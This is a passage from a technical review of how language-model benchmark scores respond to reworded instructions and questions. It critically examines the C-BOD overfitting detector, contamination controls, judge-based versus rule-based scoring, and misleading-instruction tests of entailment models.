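Real models cover this whole range. Lior and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 or early 2025. On MMLU, the standard deviation was below 0.7 points for two of the five and about 5.6 for another. By the same calculation, two versions would be enough for the steadiest models, and the least steady would need about 85. These figures include changes in the labels and order of the options, so they don't measure instruction sensitivity alone.

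The recipe's result therefore depends heavily on the reference model. The small Llama 3.1 8B gave a safe upper limit for Llama 3.3 70B, but a reference model whose scores vary little between versions would suggest too few for a model whose scores vary more. The recipe also tends to underestimate the number when many versions are needed, because it compares subsets with the 100 results they came from, so a subset of all 100 would match perfectly. With a σ of 5 points, it would give about 41 versions at 90 per cent confidence, although a large pool requires 68.

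Its check on the variance is almost meaningless at the suggested setting. The margin is 0.01 for both the mean and the variance, but the largest variance the researchers report is 0.0051, so a tester could estimate every variance as zero and still pass. Reporting instruction sensitivity requires a much tighter margin for the variance.

Using the same number of wordings for every item is also wasteful. Habba and colleagues found that a model got some items right under every version and others always wrong, and further wordings of those items add nothing. To save money on model judges, Subasic and colleagues used this idea to train a small classifier that predicts which items would get the same verdict under all five wordings. They ran all five only on the other items, which reduced the average from 5 calls per item to 1.99.

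## Rewording the questions to detect overfitting: C-BOD

To find memorised items, a tester has to reword the questions themselves. C-BOD (Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector), published by Cohen Inger and colleagues in 2025, does this while keeping the instruction and answer options unchanged. The model always reads "Select the best answer from the given options", with a request to reply with only a letter. C-BOD therefore tests whether a model is familiar with the benchmark's items, not with its instructions. The researchers interpret a lower score on the reworded questions as overfitting, meaning that the model relies on the benchmark's exact wording instead of the questions' meaning.

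### How C-BOD reaches a verdict

1. A language model rewords every question, at a strength μ that the tester sets.
2. The model under test answers both versions of every question.
3. A program counts b, the questions that the model got right only in the original wording, and c, the questions it got right only in the new wording.
4. McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, and b is larger, C-BOD flags the model as overfitted.

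For example, "When did the first Jaina temples appear?" became "At what point in time were the initial Jaina temples established?"

The strength μ is the rewriting model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. It is a poor measure of how much the text changes. DeepSeek's rewordings at a strength of 1.0 stayed closer to the originals than Claude 3.5 Haiku's at 0.5, with average embedding similarities of 0.883 and 0.829. With GPT-4o mini as the rewriter, tripling the strength from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the similarity only from 0.954 to 0.942.

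McNemar's test ignores the questions that a model got right both times or wrong both times, and uses only those where the result changed:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If rewording made no difference on average, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Suppose a model takes MMLU, which has 14,079 questions in the version used here, with b = 900 and c = 700. In 1,600 tosses, the expected number of heads is 800 and the standard deviation is 20, so 900 is five standard deviations above that. The formula gives 200² / 1,600 = 25, which is five squared. A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and a value of 25 or more would occur by chance less than once in a million tests.

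The loss in this example is only 200 questions, or 1.4 percentage points. With the same number of changes, a net loss of 80 questions, less than 0.6 points, would still be significant. On a benchmark this large, a significant result therefore means only that the loss is probably not zero. The test also does not show what caused the loss.

The published results give the difference between b and c but not the two counts. However, a minimum for their sum can be worked out for Llama 3.2 3B, which had a net loss of 89 correct answers under Claude's rewordings. The loss was not significant, which is possible only if b + c was above 2,060, so the model's result changed on more than 14 per cent of the questions. Memorising the original wording could explain the changes for the worse, but not the improvements, which must have occurred on nearly a thousand questions.

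### Losses on MMLU

Cohen Inger and colleagues tested 27 open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on two rewordings of MMLU, one by Claude and one by DeepSeek. Scores fell by an average of 2.15 per cent on Claude's version and 1.87 per cent on DeepSeek's. The drop was significant for 22 models on Claude's version and 20 on DeepSeek's. The abstract's figure of 2.75 per cent covers only the models with a significant drop, whose scores fell by an average of 2.75 per cent on Claude's version and 2.78 per cent on DeepSeek's.

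These percentages are all relative to the model's original score, so the losses are smaller in percentage points. On Claude's version, the 27 models averaged about 200 fewer correct answers, a drop of 1.4 percentage points.

The researchers also ran five of OpenAI's models on Claude's version. The table shows results for some of the open models and three of OpenAI's.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Net loss of correct answers | Loss in points | Loss as a share of the original score (%) |
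|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.1 | 3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.2 | 249 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.1 | 89 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 27B | 73.2 | 356 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Phi-4 15B | 76.8 | 294 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 69.7 | 302 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 83.9 | 339 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 90.6 | 310 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Among the open models, larger and more accurate ones tended to lose more accuracy on the reworded questions. The researchers' fitted curve predicts a loss of 1.3 per cent for a model with 1 billion parameters and 3.3 per cent for one with 27 billion. They suggest that larger models have more capacity to memorise superficial patterns, and that high MMLU scores partly reflect such memorisation.

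The individual results are more scattered than the curve suggests. Qwen2.5 1.5B, one of the smallest models, lost the most. The paper illustrates the trend with the Gemma family, but two of the five Gemma results for DeepSeek's version are identical to those of other models (Qwen3 4B and GLM-4 9B), which looks like a copying error. OpenAI's five models do not show the trend either. They all lost between 2.1 and 2.6 points, although their original accuracy ranged from 70 to 91 per cent.

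### What faulty rewordings would do to the scores

A trend like this can arise without any memorisation. Suppose that a share e of the rewordings is faulty, and that a model's accuracy on those questions falls to the 25 per cent it would get by guessing among four options. A model with an original accuracy of A then loses

loss = e × (A − 0.25)

If e is 3 per cent, a model at 85 per cent loses 0.03 × 0.60, or 1.8 points, while a model at 45 per cent loses 0.6 points. The stronger model loses three times as much because it had more correct answers to lose. C-BOD divides each loss by the model's original score, which reduces the difference but does not remove it, since the losses become 2.1 and 1.3 per cent.

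The 27 open models averaged 59 per cent on the original questions. At that accuracy, faults in about 4 per cent of the reworded questions would account for the whole average loss of 1.4 points.

Whether 4 per cent is plausible depends on the quality checks, which were more thorough than most. OpenAI's o3 compared every rewording with its original and flagged 1 or 2 per cent, which the researchers corrected. They also reviewed by hand every rewording with an embedding similarity below 0.7. In all, people checked about a fifth of the MMLU questions. By the end, o3 flagged none of the rewordings. If these checks caught nearly every faulty rewording, e is close to zero and the calculation explains very little.

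But the hand review concentrated on rewordings that an automatic check had picked out, so it cannot show how many faults passed both checks. Faghih and colleagues measured something similar for their own reworded questions. They filtered them with a model judge and a program that tests whether each version implies the other, then had people read about 1,250 pairs. The readers accepted 92 to 98 per cent of the pairs, depending on the dataset, which leaves 2 to 8 per cent in doubt after filtering. The 4 per cent needed here falls within that range.

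Some of C-BOD's published examples are also questionable. The paper prints six questions that Qwen3 14B answered correctly only in the original wording. One mathematics question says that 7 divided by the reciprocal of an integer equals 4, but its rewording says that 7 divided by the integer equals 4, which is a different equation. As printed, neither equation has a whole-number solution. In a biology question, "a characteristic of bacteria" became "a defining trait of bacterial organisms", which is narrower because not every characteristic is a defining one. Faulty rewordings should be more common among such examples than in the full set, since they can cause a model to change a right answer to a wrong one. Still, the researchers chose these examples to illustrate overfitting. Their explanations of each failure are also guesses, because the model was told to reply with only a letter.

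Faulty rewordings cannot be the only cause of the losses. By the formula, GPT-5 mini should have lost about one and a half times as much as GPT-4.1 nano, but they lost nearly the same. To explain Qwen2.5 1.5B's loss, 13 per cent of the rewordings would have to be faulty, although it was given the same questions as the other models. Some rewordings may keep a question's meaning but make it harder, and more so for some models than for others. C-BOD would count the resulting losses as overfitting too.

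The second benchmark, GPQA, provides a rough check on the overfitting explanation. It was newer and less widely used, and Cohen Inger and colleagues believe that overfitting had not yet affected it much. If overfitting were the main cause of the drops, rewording should therefore have lowered GPQA scores only slightly. Instead, the six models tested lost 2.8 points on average at the lowest rewording strength, twice the average on MMLU, and Gemma 7B fell from 46.5 to 41.6 per cent. The comparison is loose, because this version of GPQA has only 546 questions and a different model reworded them, but it suggests that memorisation is not the main cause.

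### The choice of rewriter

If scores fell mainly because models had memorised the original wording, any faithful rewording should lower them. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) allows a test of this. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reworded the same set of about 31,600 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ARC and two other benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B then answered the original and both reworded versions, with the options in eight different orders.

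| Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy (%) | Original | Gemini's rewording | Claude's rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.2 |
| Mathematics | 59.7 | 53.8 | 58.2 |

On general knowledge, one rewriter lowered the score and the other raised it. On mathematics, both lowered it, one by four times as many points as the other. A tester using only Gemini might have concluded that the model was overfitted, while one using only Claude might have found almost no sign of it. Both rewriters had the correct answer, so some of their wordings may contain hints, which could explain the higher score on general knowledge.

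These figures are from before Choi selected the final questions. The finished benchmark keeps only about a third of the original questions, those that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly under all eight orders of the options for only one or two of the three wordings. This selection makes *RoParQ* a demanding test of consistency, but it also means that the benchmark can't be used to measure how common inconsistency is, and it puts Llama 3.1 8B at a disadvantage against every other model.

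Choi scores consistency with a measure called XParaCon. For each question, it takes the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the three wordings, then averages this over all questions and converts it to a logarithm:

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

An increase of 1 in the score means the average standard deviation has halved. On general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.19, Llama 3.1 405B 3.27 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.43, which correspond to average standard deviations of 0.22, 0.10 and 0.09. Larger models were generally steadier, the opposite of the trend in C-BOD. But the measure does not depend on accuracy. On mathematics, Mistral 7B scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B, although it was correct 34 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B was correct 74 per cent of the time.

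Weak rewriters can produce much larger losses. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, on ARC. Each model answered about 600 questions that the other had reworded, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. Automatic checks rejected only rewordings that were empty, too short or identical to the original. Navarro Carranza read some of the rewordings and found that the models had added or left out information. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on the harder half of ARC fell from 89 to 83 per cent, and one faulty rewording in ten would be enough to explain that loss.

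Rewordings by small models often fail stricter checks. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), the even smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B had up to three attempts at rewording each of 200 questions. A rewording was accepted only if two independent entailment models both classified it and the original as implying each other. Only 138 questions ended up with an accepted rewording. Such checks also reject some good rewordings, so those of the other 62 questions were not necessarily all faulty.

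*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026), a more recent test on MMLU, reports that six models lost an average of 5.1 points when the questions were reworded. This average is weak evidence, because the test used only 100 questions and two of the models had odd results. GPT-4o, which wrote the rewordings, scored 8.9 points higher on them than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29 per cent on the originals, close to guessing, which suggests that the scoring program could not parse many of its replies.

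### Rankings across 34 models

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, ran the largest of these tests, with 34 models and almost 53,000 questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five rewordings of each question. To get a range of possible scores for each model, the researchers randomly picked either the original or one of the rewordings for each question, with all six versions included, and repeated this 1,000 times. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher with the original wording than they typically did with these random mixes, five scored about the same and one scored lower.

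The order of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau between the original ranking and the ranking by median score was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. Someone who only wanted to know which model is better could therefore have used the original questions. The stable rankings do not explain why the scores fell, though, because either memorisation shared by all the models or a batch of bad rewordings would leave the order unchanged.

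Some of the rewordings may be bad. Lunardi and colleagues did not check them by hand, and they told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations, which is difficult when a question asks which option is not true. They also told it to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". Each item in HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, is an unfinished passage with possible continuations as options, so GPT-4o mini could follow this instruction by finishing the passage and leave no option that fits. As evidence of quality, the researchers point out that the first and fifth rewordings gave the same average accuracy, 54 per cent. This shows that the rewordings were about as hard as one another, but not that they were as hard as the originals.

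This study agrees with C-BOD that more accurate models are more sensitive to rewording, but only for models with fewer than about 15 billion parameters, a group that includes all but one of C-BOD's open models. Among these smaller models, the correlation between accuracy and giving the same answer across wordings was −0.51. Among larger models it was 0.79, so the more accurate ones were more consistent. Part of the explanation for the negative correlation is probably trivial. Six of the models had nearly identical scores, close to 25 per cent on every benchmark, as if they always picked the same option, and rewording would not change the answers of a model that did this.

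Lunardi and colleagues also suspect memorisation, because more models lost accuracy on the older benchmarks. But there were only six benchmarks, and the correlation (−0.33) was not significant.

### Unpublished questions and clean models as controls

The most direct way to find the cause is the control for item memorisation described earlier, which rewords unpublished questions in the same way. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) ran this control on five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC, and wrote 60 unpublished mathematics questions and 40 unpublished science questions. A language model that was not being tested wrote two rewordings of each question. Rewording changed scores on the published questions by between -4.5 and +2.5 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Giving the models longer to answer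 on GSM8K and scoring ARC differently did not change this conclusion.

Both this test and Navarro Carranza's included Qwen2.5 7B, which answered with a letter each time. It lost 6 or 7 points on ARC's harder questions when Mistral 7B had reworded them, but gained 1 point in *CleanScore*. The quality of the rewordings is the most likely reason for the difference, although the questions came from different parts of ARC and Navarro Carranza ran a compressed version of the model.

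*CleanScore*'s failure to find an effect is weak evidence that the models were clean, because its control sets were too small. In simulations, its full decision rule detected an artificial advantage of 10 points in only 5 per cent of tests on GSM8K and 11 per cent on ARC. A loss of 1.4 points, the average in C-BOD, would be far too small for it to detect.

A model known to be clean can serve as the control instead. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed published results for versions of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. On HellaSwag, rewording alone lowered the clean models' scores by about 21 points, as much as it lowered the contaminated models' scores, so C-BOD would have flagged all of them. After Xiao and Cheng subtracted the clean model's drop, the remaining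 drop averaged 18.7 points for models trained on the test set and −1.2 for two models trained only on legitimate material. Across 47 public models and four benchmarks, rankings on the original and reworded questions correlated at 0.997, which supports Lunardi and colleagues' finding that rankings are stable.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, score the rewording itself by its fidelity, the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result before and after the change. In C-BOD's terms, with N questions, this is 1 − (b + c)/N. If the model in the earlier example were uncontaminated, the rewording would have a fidelity of 1 − 1,600/14,079, or 0.89, meaning that it changes about one result in nine even without memorisation.

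They then trained the clean models on the original questions to test whether updating the benchmark removed the advantage. They tried 20 ways of updating it, including synonyms, new sentence structure and translation, on ten models and five benchmarks. None was significantly better on all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged.

Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four small models on 100 GSM8K questions to simulate a leak, and compared the results with questions they had held back. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording, but also by 19 points on rewordings that were not in the training data. A test like C-BOD detects only the 6-point difference. One of the four models, StableLM 2 1.6B, gained slightly more on the rewordings than on the leaked text, so such a test would have found no sign of a leak.

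The researchers leaked each ARC question to a model with the text of its correct option. The model gained about as much on the reworded questions (51 points) as on the originals (49), because the rewording left the options unchanged. When the researchers reworded the options too, about 20 points of the gain remained. C-BOD also leaves the options unchanged, so a model could pass it by memorising the text of the correct options. A model trained on reworded test questions could also pass.

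## Wording or scoring: the test by Hua and colleagues

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the instruction sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring. In their account, a new wording changes the form of the answer, rule-based scoring marks the new form wrong, and researchers blame the model. Hua and colleagues doubted the earlier results because instruction-tuned models have trained on many phrasings of each task and should handle another.

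### One answer in two forms

Suppose a question about a story has the reference answer "50 years" and a model replies "Fifty years". Hua and colleagues use this example for NarrativeQA, whose questions are about novels and film scripts. The scoring program counts shared words. Half the words in the reply appear in the reference (precision), and half the words in the reference appear in the reply (recall). The program combines the two:

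F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

A correct answer therefore gets half marks. If another template leads the same model to write "50 years", the score doubles, although both answers are correct.

To avoid this, Hua and colleagues used a model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as a judge. They gave it the question, the reference answer and the reply, and asked whether the reply matched the reference.

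### Seven models under twelve templates

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three closed models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash), all from 2024 or early 2025. With help from GPT-4o, they wrote twelve templates for each of six benchmarks, except that the three multiple-choice benchmarks shared one set.

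Many of these templates are not strict paraphrases. The multiple-choice templates differ in whether they label the options with letters or numbers, and some ask for a set sentence while others end with "Response:". The instruction hardly varies for MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Several of its templates have the same text and differ only in their worked examples.

The most striking result is for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. Under rule-based scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.005 and the average accuracy was 90 per cent, about as high as the best rule-based score.

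Hua and colleagues also checked whether the models ranked in the same order under each template. They computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, for every pair of templates and averaged the results.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rule-based scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
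| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama 3.1 and 3 company models | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | All 7 | No rule available | 0.81 |

With only four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.8. An average of 0.92 is roughly what we would see if two neighbouring models changed places under three of the twelve templates. Llama 3.1 and Ministral probably changed places in roughly this way, since their averages on ARC-Challenge were less than a point apart.

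The judge did not make every ranking stable. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the multiple-choice sets, the correlation among the open models rose only to 0.50. The paper's more prominent figure of 0.90 also includes the three company models, so 12 of the 21 model pairs compare a company model with an open one. On ARC-Challenge, the company models all scored above 93 per cent and the open ones averaged between 83 and 90, so most of those pairs are easy to rank under any template. The same is probably true of GPQA Diamond.

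Hua and colleagues also found greater stability in an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, so newer models do not explain it. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation of the model's scores from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised their average from 37 to 56 per cent. Strict scoring may therefore partly explain results on models of that generation, including those of Mizrahi and colleagues, though Hua and colleagues did not rescore the earlier replies.

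At the same conference, Lior and colleagues presented the opposite conclusion, that even GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are substantially sensitive to their prompts. Both conclusions may be right, because Lior and colleagues also changed the order of the options, while all of Hua and colleagues' templates use the same order.

### What changed along with the judge

The "fifty years" example does not explain the multiple-choice results, which are the most dramatic. For those, the rule-based method compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options and did not use the model's reply.

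One template asks for an answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that obeys will start with "I", so a program that compares the probabilities of the options at that point is comparing continuations the model was not going to produce. Earlier research had found this method unreliable. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent the answers that instruction-tuned models go on to write, and are more sensitive than those answers to the format of the prompt. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that written answers are more robust, except for a Mistral model whose first token usually matched its written answer. For that model, the two methods were about equally robust.

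Replacing probabilities with a judge therefore meant that the model wrote out its answer and another model scored it. For multiple choice, Hua and colleagues do not report how a simple program would have scored the same written replies, so the improvement may come mostly from letting the model write out its answer.

The MATH results suggest that a judge is not always necessary. The program extracted the final answer from the written solution and used algebra software to check whether it was equivalent to the reference. Its scores were about as stable as the judge's. But this was an easy test, because the MATH templates vary little and the worked examples show the model how to present its answer.

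A judge can also create instability. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers on ARC-Challenge, its standard deviation was 2.0 points, the largest of the seven models. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, Gemini's standard deviation was 0.5, among the lowest. The other models' results hardly changed between the two judges. The wording of a judge's instructions can matter too. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), rewording them changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. However, those judges had to choose between two good replies, which is much harder than comparing a reply with a reference answer.

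Scoring sometimes requires neither pattern matching nor a judge. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) cites Hua and colleagues as a reason to run model-written programs on fixed numerical inputs and compare the results. This removes disputes about the form of an answer, but it only suits tasks whose output a computer can execute.

### Stable averages and changing answers

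For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues had three students hand-mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. The students agreed closely with the judge on most benchmarks. On NarrativeQA, where differently phrased answers are most common, kappa between the students' majority verdict and the judge's was only 0.67, and the students also agreed less with one another.

The same marks show how often changing the template changed whether an answer was correct. The last column is calculated from the published kappa (κ). Each answer is marked either right or wrong, so chance agreement is at least 50 per cent, and the marks for two templates picked at random can differ on at most (1 − κ) / 2 of the questions.

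| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all twelve templates | Most that two random templates can disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% | 12% |
| OpenBookQA | Gemma 2 | 80% | 14% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 | 52% | 16% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 14% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% | 11% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% | 11% |

Hua and colleagues take these results as further evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is hard to accept for GPQA Diamond, where the verdict changed at least once on 24 of the 50 questions, or for MATH, where it changed on 16. Humans gave these verdicts, so strict scoring cannot explain the changes. However, one odd answer in twelve is enough to rule out perfect agreement on a question, so the rate of perfect agreement will fall as a tester adds templates. The last column is a fairer guide to the effect of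 rewording a prompt once.

The averages can still be stable if the changes in verdict largely cancel out, as they did when Faghih and colleagues reworded questions. Guessing would have this effect. Suppose a model gives the same answer to half the questions on a four-option test whatever the template, and guesses afresh each time on the other half. Twelve correct guesses are practically impossible, so a guessed question gets the same verdict all twelve times only if every guess is wrong, which has a probability of 0.75¹², or 3 per cent. The verdicts would then agree on 50 + 0.5 × 3, or about 52 per cent of the questions, the same as in the GPQA Diamond sample. Yet on a test of 1,000 questions, the number of correct guesses would have a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 10, so the average would typically move by only one point.

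This simplification implies that two templates would disagree on 19 per cent of the questions, slightly more than the table allows, so Gemma 2's guesses must have been partly consistent across templates. The models always chose the most probable next token, so a guess here means that some options were almost equally probable and the template determined which ranked first.

If guessing is the cause, the model followed the instruction to choose an option but could not identify the correct one, so the changed answers are not evidence that it misinterpreted the instruction. Counting the templates under which it answered each question correctly would help to test this. It should answer a guessed question correctly under about three of the twelve templates, and a question it misses only because of one confusing template under eleven. The published figures do not include these counts.

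MATH needs a different explanation because its problems have no answer options to guess from. A small slip in a long calculation can change the final answer. Changing the worked examples could cause such a slip as easily as changing the instruction.

### FormatSpread's gap of 76 points

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. Their tool, FormatSpread, looks for the best and worst formats for a task, and for LLaMA 2 13B the gap between them reached 76 percentage points. They varied capitalization, spacing, separators and option numbering but kept the words the same, so the figure measures the effect of formatting, not paraphrasing.

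Unreadable replies cannot explain this gap. By default, Sclar and colleagues counted the valid option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so every item had a readable answer. They also tried a stricter rule, which required the reply to begin with the expected answer. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points under the default method and 12 to 28 points, depending on the model, under the stricter rule.

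Under the strict rule, much of the variation came from replies that named no valid option. The correlation between accuracy and the share of replies that named any valid option, right or wrong, was above 0.93 for the Falcon models and between 0.64 and 0.76 for the LLaMA 2 models. This fits Hua and colleagues' argument well.

However, the default method compares probabilities, which Hua and colleagues also consider unreliable. One task, in which the model decides whether a stereotype concerns gender, profession, race or religion, gives a reason to share their doubts:

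| Format | Most probable valid option | Reply must begin with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Colon after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 61.2% |
| No colon | 82.6% | 33.2% |

Removing the colons raised accuracy by 78 points under one scoring rule and lowered it by 28 under the other. If both results come from the same model, which is not clear from the tables, neither format is simply better. The 76-point gap shows how much a score based on probabilities can change, but it is weaker evidence that the model's written answers would have changed as much. The models are also old, and the LLaMA 2 versions were apparently not instruction-tuned.

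### Free generation against forced choice

The scoring method may matter even when nearly all the replies are in the right form. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Jaekeol Choi (2026) had Qwen3 8B decide whether a product was relevant to a shopping search, under ten instructions. In free generation, the model wrote its answer and a program checked whether it began with "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". In forced choice, the program took whichever full label the model gave the higher probability. Choi tested the model before and after training it on the task, with one version trained on only the first instruction and another on only the last.

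| | Free generation: mean accuracy | Free generation: standard deviation | Forced choice: mean accuracy | Forced choice: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.6 | 1.21 | 65.5 | 1.36 |
| Trained with the first instruction | 67.2 | 1.41 | 67.4 | 1.19 |
| Trained with the last instruction | 67.0 | 1.71 | 67.2 | 1.38 |

Training seems to have made the model more sensitive to wording under free generation, but it did not do so under forced choice. Average accuracy was almost the same either way, and 99.8 per cent of the written labels were valid, so Choi rules out formatting failures as the explanation.

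The differences are tiny, though. The accuracies are consistent with a test of 600 items, and on a test of that size the largest gap between the two methods' standard deviations, 0.33 points, is two items. Choi gives confidence intervals for another dataset but not for this comparison. The result is a good reason not to compare standard deviations from different scoring methods, but it shows little else.

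The same data contain some evidence of template recognition. Each trained version did better than the other on the instruction it was trained with, by 1.3 to 1.5 points under free generation and 1.0 to 1.1 under forced choice. The advantage is small, but it appears for both versions and under both scoring methods, so at least some effects of familiar wording are probably not artefacts of the scoring.

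### When the answer format is part of the task

A judge that ignores the format of an answer is the wrong remedy when software has to read the reply, because a correct category is useless if the software can't parse it. Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) measured correctness and format separately in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*. Eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters sorted 4,000 news items into four categories. They had to reply only in JSON, with the category, a short supporting quotation and a list of three key phrases. Each model received an original prompt and three rewordings.

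For most of the models, rewording changed few of the categories but sometimes ruined the format. Qwen2.5 7B met all the requirements in 50.3 per cent of replies to the original prompt and 0.7 per cent of replies to the first rewording, yet 94 per cent of its categories stayed the same. In one reply to the first rewording, the category "Sports" was correct but the brackets around the list of phrases were missing, so the JSON was invalid. A benchmark that read categories only from valid JSON would have scored the model at most 31 per cent under this rewording. Olmo 3 7B was an exception, whose categories matched in at most 35 per cent of cases. It was almost as inconsistent when the original prompt was repeated.

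Qwen2.5's failures may be due to a difference between the prompts that Maiti and Chowdhury do not discuss. The original prompt and the second rewording specify that the key phrases must be "a list", while the other two rewordings specify only three "substrings". Qwen2.5 met all the requirements in 50 and 58 per cent of replies to the prompts with the word "list", and in 1 and 8 per cent of replies to those without it. The rewordings were therefore not quite equivalent. Llama 3 8B does not follow this pattern, so the missing word is not the whole explanation. The 150-token limit on replies may also have cut some of them off before the closing bracket.

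The score depends heavily on how much the format counts. For the same replies to the original prompt, Mistral 7B would get 97 per cent for including usable JSON, 43 per cent for meeting the requirements on its content, and 15 per cent for writing only JSON, as instructed.

A reasonable rule is to score the format of an answer only if the instruction asks for that format and the answer's use depends on it. Every wording of the instruction then has to state the requirement equally clearly. Marking "fifty" wrong because the reference answer is "50" breaks this rule if the instruction didn't ask for digits. In a test of knowledge or reasoning, a model should not lose points for missing a format that only makes scoring easier. Where content and format both matter, a benchmark can publish one score for correct content and another for correct content in the required format, along with the instruction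 sensitivity of each.

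## Instructions that ask for a different task: entailment tests and robot control

To test whether a model follows the instruction or guesses the task from the input, a tester can give it an instruction for a different task and see whether its behaviour changes. Paraphrasing the instruction for the same task cannot show which of the two the model is doing.

Imagine three models that all do well on a benchmark with its published wording.

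| Imagined model | Known wording | Paraphrase | Misleading instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises templates | Does the task | Often fails | Does whatever it associates with that wording, if anything |
| Guesses the task from the input | Does the task | Does the task | Does the original task anyway |
| Follows the instruction | Does the task | Does the task | Does the task it is asked to do |

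Testers still need paraphrases to detect a model that recognises templates. If the misleading wording appeared in its training data, such a model may switch to the task that usually goes with that wording, and so appear to follow instructions.

Real models can also combine strategies. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, Flan-T5 11B did about as well with wrong but familiar instructions as with correct new ones. It may have taken the form of the answer from the template and guessed the rest from the test item.

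A model should get a low score on the original task if it obeys a misleading instruction, but also if it is confused. The test is therefore much more informative if the tester can also see whether the model did the task described in the instruction.

### Five kinds of instruction for entailment

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) ran an early test of this kind on entailment, where the model decides whether one sentence, the premise, shows that another, the hypothesis, is true. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 instruction templates in five categories before running any of them.

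| Category | What the model reads besides the two sentences |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that", before the hypothesis |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as", before the hypothesis |
| Extremely misleading | A question about whether the text is sports news |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock |
| Null | Nothing |

The researchers trained most of the models on 4 to 256 labelled items in a single template and tested them on new items in the same template. The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. GPT-3 had no further training and instead read 16 examples in its prompt. Replacing an irrelevant instruction with a proper one made no practical difference to how fast any model learned, whatever the number of examples. It should have helped if the models were using the instruction.

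Misleading instructions had less consistent effects. The T0 models learned better from moderately misleading templates than from extremely misleading ones, while ALBERT did the opposite. Webson and Pavlick write that every model did significantly better with proper instructions than with at least one kind of misleading instruction, but their table of significance tests shows no such difference for GPT-3 or the smallest T5 model. Omitting the instruction hurt nearly every model.

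These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the labelled examples show the model which answers count as correct. A model that understood the instruction could still learn from the examples to disregard it.

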